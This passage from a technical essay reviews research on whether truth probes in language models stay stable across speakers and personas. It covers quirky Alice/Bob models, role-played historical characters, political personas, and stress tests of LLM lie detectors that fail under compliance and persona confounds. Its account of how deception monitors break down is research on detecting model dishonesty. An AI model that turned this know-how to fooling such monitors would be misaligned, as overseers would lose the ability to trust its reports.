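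The speaker test would compare this Alice with an ordinary one on the same text, using one frozen probe. A probe that follows her should flip only when the text is about a company, so the other topics are a useful control. But according to the prompt, Alice avoids the word "company" even though the text is about one. She seems to know the right answer, so the feature would follow what she says rather than what she believes. The test sentence has the same problem. It begins "Alice says", so a probe that outputs her wrong answer is correct about what she says.

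The result may also be specific to Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate with either version of Alice, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three newer models, where ordinary CCS was highly accurate. The explicit-opinion experiment is a much better place to start.

### A character who misses something

The story of Noor and the swapped milk is nearly a speaker test. Its two versions differ only in whether Noor sees the swap, and the statement about the milk stays the same. A feature for the facts should have the same value in both versions, while a feature for Noor's belief should flip.

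Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained their probes on 100 random splits of the data. On Mistral-7B, the probe on the best attention head for the facts was right 97.7 percent of the time when the character saw the change and 97.8 percent when the character missed it. If the test data contain both versions of every story, this probe's reading flips in at most 4.5 percent of the pairs, because a flip requires an error in one version. The probe on the best head for the character's belief was right 80.7 and 76.2 percent of the time. It must therefore have been right in both versions of at least 56.9 percent of the pairs, and its reading flips in all of those, so a speaker test would easily have separated the two probes.

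A probe can detect a feature that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations along the probes' directions and asked the model what the character believed. The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral-7B answered correctly.

| Push | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| A random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
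| Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Pushing the model towards the character's belief alone had no useful effect. The most effective push came from a probe trained to distinguish all four combinations of belief and fact. So the direction that predicts a belief isn't necessarily the one that controls the model's answers about it, and a speaker test examines only the direction that predicts the belief.

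On DeepSeek-7B, the same combined push raised accuracy on mistaken characters from 47 to 74 percent but lowered it on characters who were not mistaken from 73 to 63 percent. The share of stories with both versions right barely changed, going from 37 to 38 percent. The push seems to have changed the model's bias toward one answer more than how well it tracks beliefs. On Mistral, the direction carried over to a differently written set of stories, where accuracy on false beliefs rose from 63.8 to 71.0 percent.

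These were small models from 2023. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, later work found that larger size and instruction tuning improve the representation of beliefs. However, the representation of a character's belief still shifts with irrelevant changes in wording, while that of the all-knowing view is fairly stable. A belief feature may therefore fail a speaker test partly because it is sensitive to wording, which is another reason to measure the noise floor separately for each candidate.

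A model's answers about one character can also depend on what another character knows. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found this in Olmo2 13b, even though the character it asked about always knew where the object was. Putting Ana and Ben in the same prompt could cause a similar problem, so using one speaker per prompt is safer.

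*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports the most awkward newer result for the speaker test. Its experiments copy a small part of the activations from one prompt into another and check whether the answer changes. In Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, the part that holds the colour in "Anna believes the cup is blue" affected answers about the real colour 89 to 95 percent as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. Another part, at the position of the question, determines whether the model answers with the belief or with reality.

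Suppose that truth values work the same way, and that a researcher reads the shared part at the end of a plain sentence such as "The cup is red". The paper found that a plain question defaults to reality, so the reading would stay fixed for Ana and Ben and the feature would pass. At the end of "Ben thinks the cup is red", the same feature would follow Ben's belief and fail. The researcher can easily run the test with both kinds of sentence and be suspicious of any feature that passes only one. A pass on the plain sentence may still be useful, as long as nobody later applies the probe to sentences about beliefs.

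### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* uses training to build in the speaker's belief, which the prompt supplies in the settings so far. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. Each learned to be right for "Alice" and to make one kind of mistake for "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high. In another set, he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital.

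Before running anything, the researchers wrote down several ways in which a model might do this, and the speaker test predicts something different for each:

- The model computes only what the character in the prompt would answer. The test rejects that feature and finds nothing to keep.
- The model computes Alice's answers and Bob's answers in every prompt. Both features stay fixed, so both pass.
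- The model computes the truth, or some typical character's view, in every prompt and then adjusts its output to suit the name. Only this central feature passes.

They trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The score is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in his own prompts. All probes are scored against the truth, so one that switched to Bob's answers would score around zero, and one that ignored the name would score around 100 percent. "Easy" and "hard" in the table mean the easiest and hardest quarters of each set.

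| Probe | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob | Trained on everything, hard Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% | |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% | |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest variation between pairs | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The best probe mostly ignored the name, which counts against the idea that these models compute only the current character's answers. On hard questions it reached an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The average covers a wide range, from 92 percent recovered on the sentiment of product reviews to 40 percent on school science questions. (Two sets gave meaningless percentages because the floor and the ceiling were almost equal.)

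Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe gets 95 percent of the way from chance to its best performance on the kind of data it was trained on, a rule that needs no labels from Bob's prompts. In a speaker test, a feature found by the same procedure could pass at one layer and fail a few layers later, so it makes sense to test every layer before concluding that a model has no stable truth feature.

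The last column of the table is discouraging for attempts to find truth by searching over many speakers at once. CCS recovered 54 percent when it trained only on Alice's easy questions and 15 percent when it trained on everything, including Bob's prompts. More variety in the speakers didn't help, since the CCS loss doesn't reward ignoring the speaker. Adding an explicit penalty when the feature changes with the speaker might do better.

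These scores are the closest thing to a measured speaker test on a feature with known behaviour, but AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks true claims above false ones within Bob's prompts. If the name "Bob" lowered every reading by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, though the speaker share would rise. Comparing the readings for the same question under both names would show whether this happens, and the researchers have released the models and data needed.

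Four of the sets would need rewriting first, because their prompts ask questions like "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?" The right answer depends on what Bob thinks, so a truth feature should follow Bob's belief. The arithmetic sets avoid this problem because they state a sum and then give the name.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict Bob's wrong answers in his prompts, then tested them on Alice's. These probes didn't switch to following the model's output either. If they kept predicting Bob's answers, the models contain a stable but reliably wrong feature that would pass the speaker test. This is quite plausible, since "is this the largest city in the region?" has the same answer whoever is asking. A few trusted labels would catch Bob's mistake about capitals, but they would help less if the labellers shared his errors.

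Some methods did much worse when the wording varied. When the researchers used many prompt templates with Mistral 7B instead of one, CCS went from recovering 67 percent of the gap to recovering none, while logistic regression on contrast pairs only fell from 87 to 83 percent. Transfer was better overall with more capable base models, which is encouraging, though all of these models are now old. Quirky models are still used as a benchmark, for example in *MechELK* (2026), which tests models up to Llama-3-70B. The characters in quirky models are simple, just two names attached to a few kinds of mistake, whereas *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses historical figures with whole systems of belief.

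### The professor and the party line

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried the methods on Llama 3.1 8B in a setting closer to real use than Alice's film reviews. Each prompt contained a school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the methods had to identify the correct one. In one condition, the user also mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random.

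Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. These included both label-free methods and "easy-to-hard" ones, which train on easy labelled questions in the hope that the result also works on hard ones. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

A method's accuracy can drop by only 10 points even when the professor's opinion determines its answers on far more than 10 percent of the problems. Suppose a method normally gets 80 percent right, but its answers now match the professor's opinion on a third of the problems, whatever that opinion is. It gets half of those right by chance and 80 percent of the others, which makes 70 percent overall. A speaker test would measure that third directly by presenting each problem twice, once with the professor right and once with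 the professor wrong.

It would not show why the reading moved. A professor's answer is good evidence, and the model was probably unsure about many of the solutions because it had to judge them without writing out any reasoning. A truth feature should then move too, as it should with any testimony on open claims. The researcher would therefore need settled problems or a professor whose answer is weak evidence.

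The same paper's political claims raise a different problem, which is worse for the speaker test. The claims came from a fact-checking website, and their accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. Most of the methods sorted them by leaning, even though the prompt was about accuracy.

The speaker test would probably reject a feature that follows the professor, but it would pass one that follows political leaning, because a statement's leaning doesn't depend on who repeats it. The negation requirement may not help either, since denying a left-wing claim often produces a right-wing one. Such a feature behaves much like one that tracks what people on the left believe, whoever the speaker is. Nobody appears to have checked this by changing the speakers of these statements. The experiment would be easy and worth doing, because the speaker test is predicted to fail to reject this feature.

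Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to fix the methods. First, they combined many probes, hoping that at least one would track truth. They used up to 256 of the directions along which the contrast pairs vary most, and weighted each direction either by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on an easy labelled set. Weighting by accuracy is close to Burns's idea of using a few labels to choose from a list of candidates. Second, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together.

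Methods that combine the directions of greatest variation worked on the political statements, where they were the only ones that favoured accuracy over political leaning. They failed on a similar task that asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, because the combined probes responded at least as much to whether the comment was toxic. Canavan and colleagues write in their summary that combining probes helps "occasionally (but not reliably)". Cluster normalisation made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

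This may be partly because the easy labels came from comparisons between numbers, such as whether one is larger than another. People on the left and right agree about those, so the labels give almost no information about whether a probe follows the truth or a party's beliefs. A handful of labelled political claims, including some that each side gets wrong, would test that.

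## When a truth feature itself moves with the persona

The speaker test rejects every feature that changes with the speaker, so it can find a truth feature only if that feature stays the same when the model adopts a persona. Some truth probes hardly respond to a persona's beliefs, while others classify the same statement as true under one persona and false under another. Whether a researcher should reject a probe of the second kind depends on why its output changed.

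### Four explanations for a moving reading

Suppose a truth probe gives "Bats are blind" a score of 0.1 when the model answers as the ordinary assistant and 0.7 when a system prompt tells it to play Ben. The difference has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A correlate | The probe measures something that usually goes with truth, such as obeying instructions | Set the correlate against truth under one persona |
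| A rotation | The model still represents the claim as false, but along another direction | Fit a new probe under the persona |
| Evidence | The prompt gave the model a reason to think that bats are blind | Give the same information without the persona |
| A changed belief | The model itself now treats the claim as true | Challenge the claim, and ask questions that depend on it |

A shift with the persona is a good reason to reject the feature only if the feature was merely a correlate of truth. That correlate may be Ben's belief, which the speaker test is meant to catch, or something less interesting. If the truth feature has rotated, it still exists, but the old probe no longer detects it. A truth feature should also move when the evidence or the model's own view changes.

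Default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie, is a useful reference point. A persona prompt cannot change default belief, because the researcher measures it without that prompt. Fine-tuning can change it by changing the assistant's weights, so the researcher has to measure it again afterward. A truth feature may still rightly differ from default belief when the prompt contains new evidence.

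### Characters from history

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* provides the best evidence that a truth feature can stay mostly fixed. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters using a detailed system prompt, up to 32 biographical facts in the context, or fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They also tried Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer the character's responses to its own and then fine-tunes it on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many unrelated topics.

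They scaled the readings so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones. They also tested how firmly each model held its false claims. In one test, they challenged a claim the model had already made with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise in reading for false claims | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
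|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When asked who they were, the fine-tuned models answered in character 98 percent of the time. Yet the readings for false beliefs of the character's era barely rose. When challenged, the models usually gave up these beliefs, often while staying in character. They stood by true claims from the same era 65 percent of the time, so they weren't backing down from everything.

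A rise of 0.05 is well within the ±0.2 bounds that seemed reasonable earlier for a speaker test, and a rise of 0.28 is outside them. But the two figures come from different kinds of statement: the smaller is for outdated beliefs, such as belief in the luminiferous aether, and the larger is an average over statements that deny historical atrocities and statements that praise the perpetrators. Praise is a value judgement, so a higher reading on those statements may reflect approval more than belief.

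The characters did affect the probe in a subtler way. Its readings fell less for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for those it would have rejected. At layer 56, this difference was 0.86 in the probe's raw units with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 characters. Raw units differ from the false-to-true scale, so 0.93 doesn't mean that accepted falsehoods moved nearly all the way to "true". At layer 30, readings fell even for plainly true statements, by 2.38 units with a system prompt, compared with 0.91 for accepted falsehoods and 1.88 for rejected ones. The layer 30 figures deserve less weight because the probe, trained on plain text, did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements at that layer.

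To test whether the difference shows that the probe partly follows the character's beliefs, the researchers replaced the biographical facts. On Llama, facts about the right character produced a difference of 0.88, facts about the other characters 0.67, and neutral facts about subjects like Antarctica 0.33. Much of the effect therefore appeared without the right character, perhaps because any historical biography makes old ideas fit the context better. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, however, only facts about the right character produced a positive difference. It seems likely that the probe follows the character's beliefs slightly, but the effect is far from the flip expected of a feature that tracks only the speaker's beliefs.

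### Political claims

Truth probes are less stable under political personas. The probes in *Persona Perspectives* stayed mostly accurate on plain facts, but their median reading for controversial liberal statements fell below 50 percent when the model played a conservative. The prompts were one sentence long and contained no arguments about the statements, so new evidence is unlikely to explain the drop.

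The controversial statements had no truth labels. GPT-5-mini wrote them in opposing pairs and predicted which party would endorse each one. For example, the false claim "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is labelled only as one conservatives were expected to endorse. The results therefore show that the readings moved, but not whether they moved away from the truth. With no persona, the probes already rated most of the liberal statements true. This could be because many of them are true, or because the model leans liberal, as it did in its ordinary answers. Adding truth labels to the statements that have a clear factual answer would help separate these possibilities.

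The probes also rated many conservative statements untrue even when the model played a conservative. The model's answers had the same pattern, and it rarely denied climate change in that role, so the probes may have detected the answer the model was about to give. They used activations from the last position of the prompt, just before the reply, where the model is most likely to be preparing its answer. The probes for historical characters used activations from the end of the statement, inside the user's message. In a side check on how personas rearrange concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, the differences between the two parties were about half as large when the researchers averaged over the whole message instead of using the last position.

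The truth direction itself could also have rotated. Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" was almost unrelated to its position between "good" and "bad", with a correlation of 0.02. When the model played a liberal, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75. When it played a conservative, "conservative" went with "good" about as strongly. The readings also moved for a truth probe built from the directions of hand-picked words such as "accurate" and "mistaken", so the problem affects more than one kind of probe. But every probe was kept the same across personas. Fitting new probes under each persona, with truth labels, would show how much of the movement was rotation.

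### True and false answers under the same persona

A common way to test a probe on personas is to compare true answers from the ordinary assistant with false answers from a character. But the system prompt then predicts the label, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the words "You are a staunch flat-earther" and ignoring the answer.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* avoids this problem with a method it calls shared-persona prefill. The researchers asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, first as the ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters who get the facts wrong, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They then placed each answer separately after the character's prompt, as though the model had just given it. The probe therefore had to distinguish, for example, "the Moon landing was real" from "the Moon landing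 was faked" while the model played a conspiracy theorist in both cases.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new one they built. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC near zero means the probe usually gives false answers higher truth scores than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Compliance test |
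|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, with labels | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
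| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe built from labelled honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it ranked the character's falsehood above the truth about two times in three. That probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, which suggests that the unfamiliar combination of prompt and answer was not the main cause of the drop.

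To find out what the probes were measuring, the researchers built three tests that set truth against something that normally accompanies it:

- Likelihood. The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After many rounds, it expects another wrong answer, so the true answer is the less likely one.
- Persona belief. The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so the false answer matches her belief without obeying an instruction.
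- Compliance. The prompt demands a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. On the compliance test, all of them scored below chance except the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, but its scores were mostly inverted. A probe that scores below chance on compliance would also fail a speaker test, because playing a conspiracy theorist properly means saying false things. A researcher who saw the reading change could easily conclude that the probe follows the character's beliefs when it actually follows obedience. The Nora test separates the two, and four of the earlier probes scored at least 0.99 on it while failing the compliance test.

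The new probe is trained like the chat-format probe in the table, except that in a third of its examples the system prompt orders the model to answer "No" (or "Yes") to every question, and the correct answer breaks that order. These examples keep the probe from using obedience as a sign of truth. It reached 0.976 under the characters' prompts, and leaving out its one additional topic, chemical symbols, made almost no difference. Both probes read the same layer of the same model, so that layer already contained a direction that tracked truth under these personas, but the older training data led to a worse one.

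A perfect score on the compliance test is less impressive than it looks, because the training examples were built to produce it. A probe that favoured disobedient answers could also do well on that test and under the characters' prompts, since the true answer is the disobedient one in both. But the new probe scored 0.978 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, where telling the truth is obedient, so it must be tracking something closer to truth than to disobedience.

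On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe's average still fell to 0.900, and its score for the Harry Potter wizard was only 0.693. Fictional characters gave the lowest score on all three models, perhaps because their worlds are coherent and the training data describe them at length. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but fell to 0.171 under the characters' prompts, so it must have been measuring another correlate.

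These scores also don't directly test whether the speaker changes the feature's readings, because AUROC would stay the same if a character lowered every reading by the same amount. The readings can be compared directly, because the dataset has the same answers under the assistant's prompt and the character's.

### Conversations that turn a reading around

Training a probe on instructions that conflict with the truth doesn't always make it stable. Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples when they trained the factuality direction for their conversation experiments, but its readings still flipped for content about the conversation's topic.

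The most informative conversation for the speaker test is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As the model took each part in turn, its truth-feature readings for questions about consciousness swung back and forth. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play, and that seems right. New evidence is a poor explanation because everything said earlier remains in the context, so a model weighing the arguments should settle or drift, not reverse whenever the part changes. A lasting change of belief explains the reversals no better.

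The much weaker effect of a science-fiction story, mentioned earlier, fits this interpretation. The text's content seems to matter less than whether the model is speaking as someone who holds the view. The model's answers changed along with the readings. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent with no prior conversation to zero after one in which it had claimed spiritual powers, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

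Replaying a script of another model's side of the conversation worked about as well as having Gemma generate its own, so scripted conversations are easy to add to a speaker test. The effect was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version and slight in the 4-billion one. Testing only a small model could therefore make a feature look more stable than it would be in a large one.

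It isn't clear whether the new probe from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* would work on these conversations, since that paper tested single exchanges. Both studies used Gemma 3 27B, so trying the probe on the replayed conversations would be easy and useful. The chakra conversation is the better test because its facts are clearer, while whether a language model has experiences is unsettled.

### When the direction turns

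A probe can stop detecting truth when the prompt changes, even if the prompt contains no persona and no new evidence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions. Probes trained with differently worded instructions pointed in similar directions, so the change came from asking for a judgement, not from the particular wording.

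At some layers, the plain-statement probes did much worse once the question appeared. But with such questions in the prompt, probes trained only on one-step sums still separated true facts from false ones perfectly at layer 25. This is what we would expect if the truth feature had rotated. Every prompt in a speaker test should therefore ask the model to do the same thing with the claim. If Ana's prompt asks for a judgement and Ben's doesn't, a good truth probe could fail for that reason alone.

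Poulis and colleagues also found that the choice of layer can make a probe fail even when the prompt stays the same. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements got almost every negated statement backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The two-dimensional truth space that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described seems to occur in the transition between these early and middle layers, so a speaker test at an early layer may mostly measure wording.

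Angles between probes can exaggerate a rotation. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and two probes can differ enormously along the quiet directions without giving different readings. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore compares probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a modified cosine,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

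where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on those data. Suppose that there are only two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and that the probes are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions, but the modified cosine is 0.83 and they mostly agree.

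Across pairs of datasets, the modified cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent. The same caution applies to claims that a persona rotates a truth feature. For example, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports an ordinary cosine of about 0.58 between truth probes from before and after emergent misalignment, which could mean a large or small change in readings. The researchers also applied the old probe to the new model and found rises at least as large as 0.28, so rotation cannot explain that rise.

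The same caution applies when a probe fails on a new kind of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes trained on one kind of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at spotting answers that the model had changed to please a user. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every kind. The paper concludes that the model has both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a blend of them. A probe reading that changes with the persona may therefore come from the narrow directions in that blend.

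The general direction may not track truth in the way the speaker test requires. One of the datasets in the joint training tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and its labels count *true* statements as lies because the user asked for falsehoods. A direction that fits both these labels and the ordinary ones has to score the same statement in opposite ways when the prompt changes. It may be a good measure of whether the model is doing what the user expects, but it would rightly fail a speaker test. Anyone who trains a probe on many personas at once should label each claim by whether it is true, not by whether saying it would be honest in context.

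Although the general direction was the most stable, it didn't seem to drive the model's answers. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B along most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while pushing it along the general direction slightly reduced that preference. Training the model as an assistant may partly explain why the narrow directions diverge. In the base version of Llama 70B, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on answers meant to please a user, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

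### A feature for truthful speakers

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed the persona hypothesis, which could explain why a truth feature would depend on the speaker. Many writers produced a model's training text, and the reliable ones tend to have things in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that predicts text well should learn to recognise this group. It could then use the writer's likely reliability to decide whether to continue with a truth or a misconception, even on topics where it has seen more misconceptions.

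The first test used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A probe that read the model's activations on a question, before it had produced any answer, could predict whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65 percent. (F1 combines the share of truthful answers the probe finds with the share of its "truthful" predictions that are correct.) That is only modestly better than guessing, and the probe may have detected questions with false assumptions built in. Fine-tuning the model on truthful answers to some questions raised its share of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39 to 74 percent, while fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions produced no improvement. Some of the rise could come from learning to say "no" to trick questions. On a second set of misconceptions, human graders found a smaller rise, from 54 to 59 percent, which was within the margin of error.

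An experiment with invented arithmetic gives more direct support. Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations, each marked with the name of the agent who wrote it. Every operation had a correct and an incorrect meaning, so the same symbol might mean addition to one agent and subtraction to another. In one version, two agents were mostly right about every operation and two were mostly wrong. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operations, so no group was generally reliable. When a reliable group existed, a probe could much more easily predict whether the model's next answer would be correct, even for operations outside the probe's training data.

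If the hypothesis is right, some truth probes partly measure whether the current speaker is generally truthful. Asking the model to play Ben should then lower the reading for every claim, including "Whales breathe air", which Ben believes. A speaker-following feature would instead rise for Ben's myths. Readings for plainly true statements fall when the model plays historical characters, which fits the hypothesis, although a long prompt could have the same effect. Subtracting each speaker's average, as suggested earlier, removes this shift. If the remaining readings still separate true claims from false ones, the feature contains information about the claims as well as the speaker, and the overall shift is not a good reason to reject it. If they don't, the feature measured only the speaker.

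### When to keep a feature that moved

Evidence in the prompt is the easiest explanation to rule out. A prompt that describes Ben but never mentions bats gives the model almost no evidence about bats. If the prompt contains information about the claim, the researcher can present that information without a character. If the reading moves just as far, it is responding to the information, and the speaker test shouldn't count the change as a failure.

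To test whether the original probe was measuring a correlate of truth or the truth feature itself rotated, a researcher can fit two new probes with trusted labels, one on the persona prompts alone and one on the persona and ordinary prompts together. If the joint probe works in both settings and its readings don't shift for new characters, the model has a stable feature that tracks the labels, and the original probe was measuring a correlate or a mixture that included one. If the joint probe fails but the persona-only probe works, a rotation is more likely. That wouldn't mean the model has lost track of the truth, but the original probe would still be useless as a monitor under that persona.

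The labelled claims must include some that Ben gets right. If Ben is the only persona and every claim is contested, the truth is always the opposite of what he believes, so a new probe could score perfectly by detecting his belief and reversing it. Adding the claims about whales and spiders prevents this. The questions in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* all concern things the character gets wrong. They are fine for testing a finished probe, but anyone who trains on them should add questions the character gets right.

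A changed belief is the hardest explanation to establish, because a model can act convinced. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the probe's reading for a statement predicted whether a fine-tuned character would defend it. The defence rate was about 7 percent for statements one standard deviation below the average reading and 27 percent for statements one standard deviation above it. This modestly supports using probe readings together with tests of whether a model defends its claims. But the models from Open Character Training still had the character's system prompt when they defended 62 percent of their false claims, so they may have believed the claims or just been better at staying in role.

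Different probes also gave different results for these models. Probes retrained after Open Character Training scored modern truths as less true than before, but the original probe did not. In a separate test, the models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model. Removing the system prompt and measuring default belief again would be a better check. If the ordinary assistant now repeats the character's errors and reasons from them, a truth feature *should* have moved, and rejecting it because of the speaker test would be a mistake.

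These explanations could excuse almost any failure, because a researcher who likes a feature can always suspect a rotation or a subtle change of belief. A test that no feature can fail doesn't help the researcher choose between features, so the researcher should decide in advance which checks to run and what result would justify keeping the feature. The case for rejecting a feature is strongest when its reading rises for settled myths Ben believes and falls for settled facts he denies, while the model's default belief and the reading of a jointly trained probe stay the same.

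## Why the belief of an idealised informed human passes the test

A candidate feature could track what a careful, well-informed person would believe instead of what is true. It could keep the same reading for every speaker, give each claim and its negation opposite values, and agree with every trusted label, because that person is right about bats, goldfish and nearly everything else that anyone can check. But it would not be the truth feature, because misleading evidence can lead that person to the wrong answer.

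### A person with stated evidence

"All the relevant evidence" is too loose a phrase for a test. It could mean whatever evidence it takes to get the right answer, and then the person is right by definition. A usable definition has to say what the person has seen. Let $E$ be a stated body of evidence, such as every scientific paper published up to last year or the complete recording from a vault's camera. Let $h$ stand for a human way of thinking, meaning the concepts that people can grasp and the probabilities a sensible person would start from. The candidate is then

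$$I_E(c) = P_h(c \mid E),$$

the probability that this person would give the claim $c$ after taking as long as necessary to think $E$ through without bias. Each choice of $E$ gives a slightly different candidate.

The speaker $s$ does not appear in the formula. Changing the prompt from Ana to Ben changes neither the evidence nor how the person reasons about it, so the conclusion stays the same. In the earlier calculation of how many speakers a test needs, a feature leaked information about the speaker through a list of weights. Those weights are all zero here, so each new speaker only adds the equation $0 = 0$, and testing more speakers cannot rule out this belief.

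Making the idealised person one of the speakers doesn't help, just as attributing a claim to "most people" doesn't remove popular opinion.

The test's result depends on whether the definition includes the prompt in $E$. If it does, Ben's remark about bats is part of the evidence, and the idealised person takes it into account just as the truth feature should. If it doesn't, $I_E(c)$ never moves, while the truth feature still moves a little, by 0.07 in the earlier example of a settled claim. A researcher who chose between candidates based only on the lowest speaker share would then choose the idealised human's belief over the truth.

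### Labels that remove popular opinion

Popular opinion passes the speaker test for the same reason, but it is much easier to rule out. Suppose labellers are right about well-studied myths 95 percent of the time and make their errors independently. A truth feature agrees with each label with probability 0.95, and a popular-opinion feature with probability 0.05. Each label that contradicts the myth therefore multiplies the odds of truth over popular opinion by 19, and three such labels multiply them by 6,859.

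The idealised human's beliefs match these labels exactly as often as the truth does. Each label therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and three thousand labels would not change them.

More or better labels of the same kind can't fix this. People can label a claim reliably only if they have good evidence about it and reason soundly from that evidence. If $E$ contains everything the labellers know, the idealised person will reach the same answer. Where $I_E(c)$ is wrong, labellers with no more evidence than $E$ have no basis for correcting it, so a researcher would have to change the evidence instead of the speaker.

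Benchmarks of misconceptions have the same limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) describes a label-free algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A high score on such questions is good evidence that a method hasn't found popular opinion instead of truth, but a method that found the beliefs of a careful, well-read person would get the same score.

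### A simulator that reasons as well as it can

The human simulator in the diamond story copies a viewer's conclusions, including the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also described a version that is much harder to detect. They modelled a person's understanding of the world as a Bayes net, a network of quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. One quantity might be the diamond's location, and another might be whether anyone has hacked the camera. The ordinary simulator fills in these values as a viewer would after watching the video.

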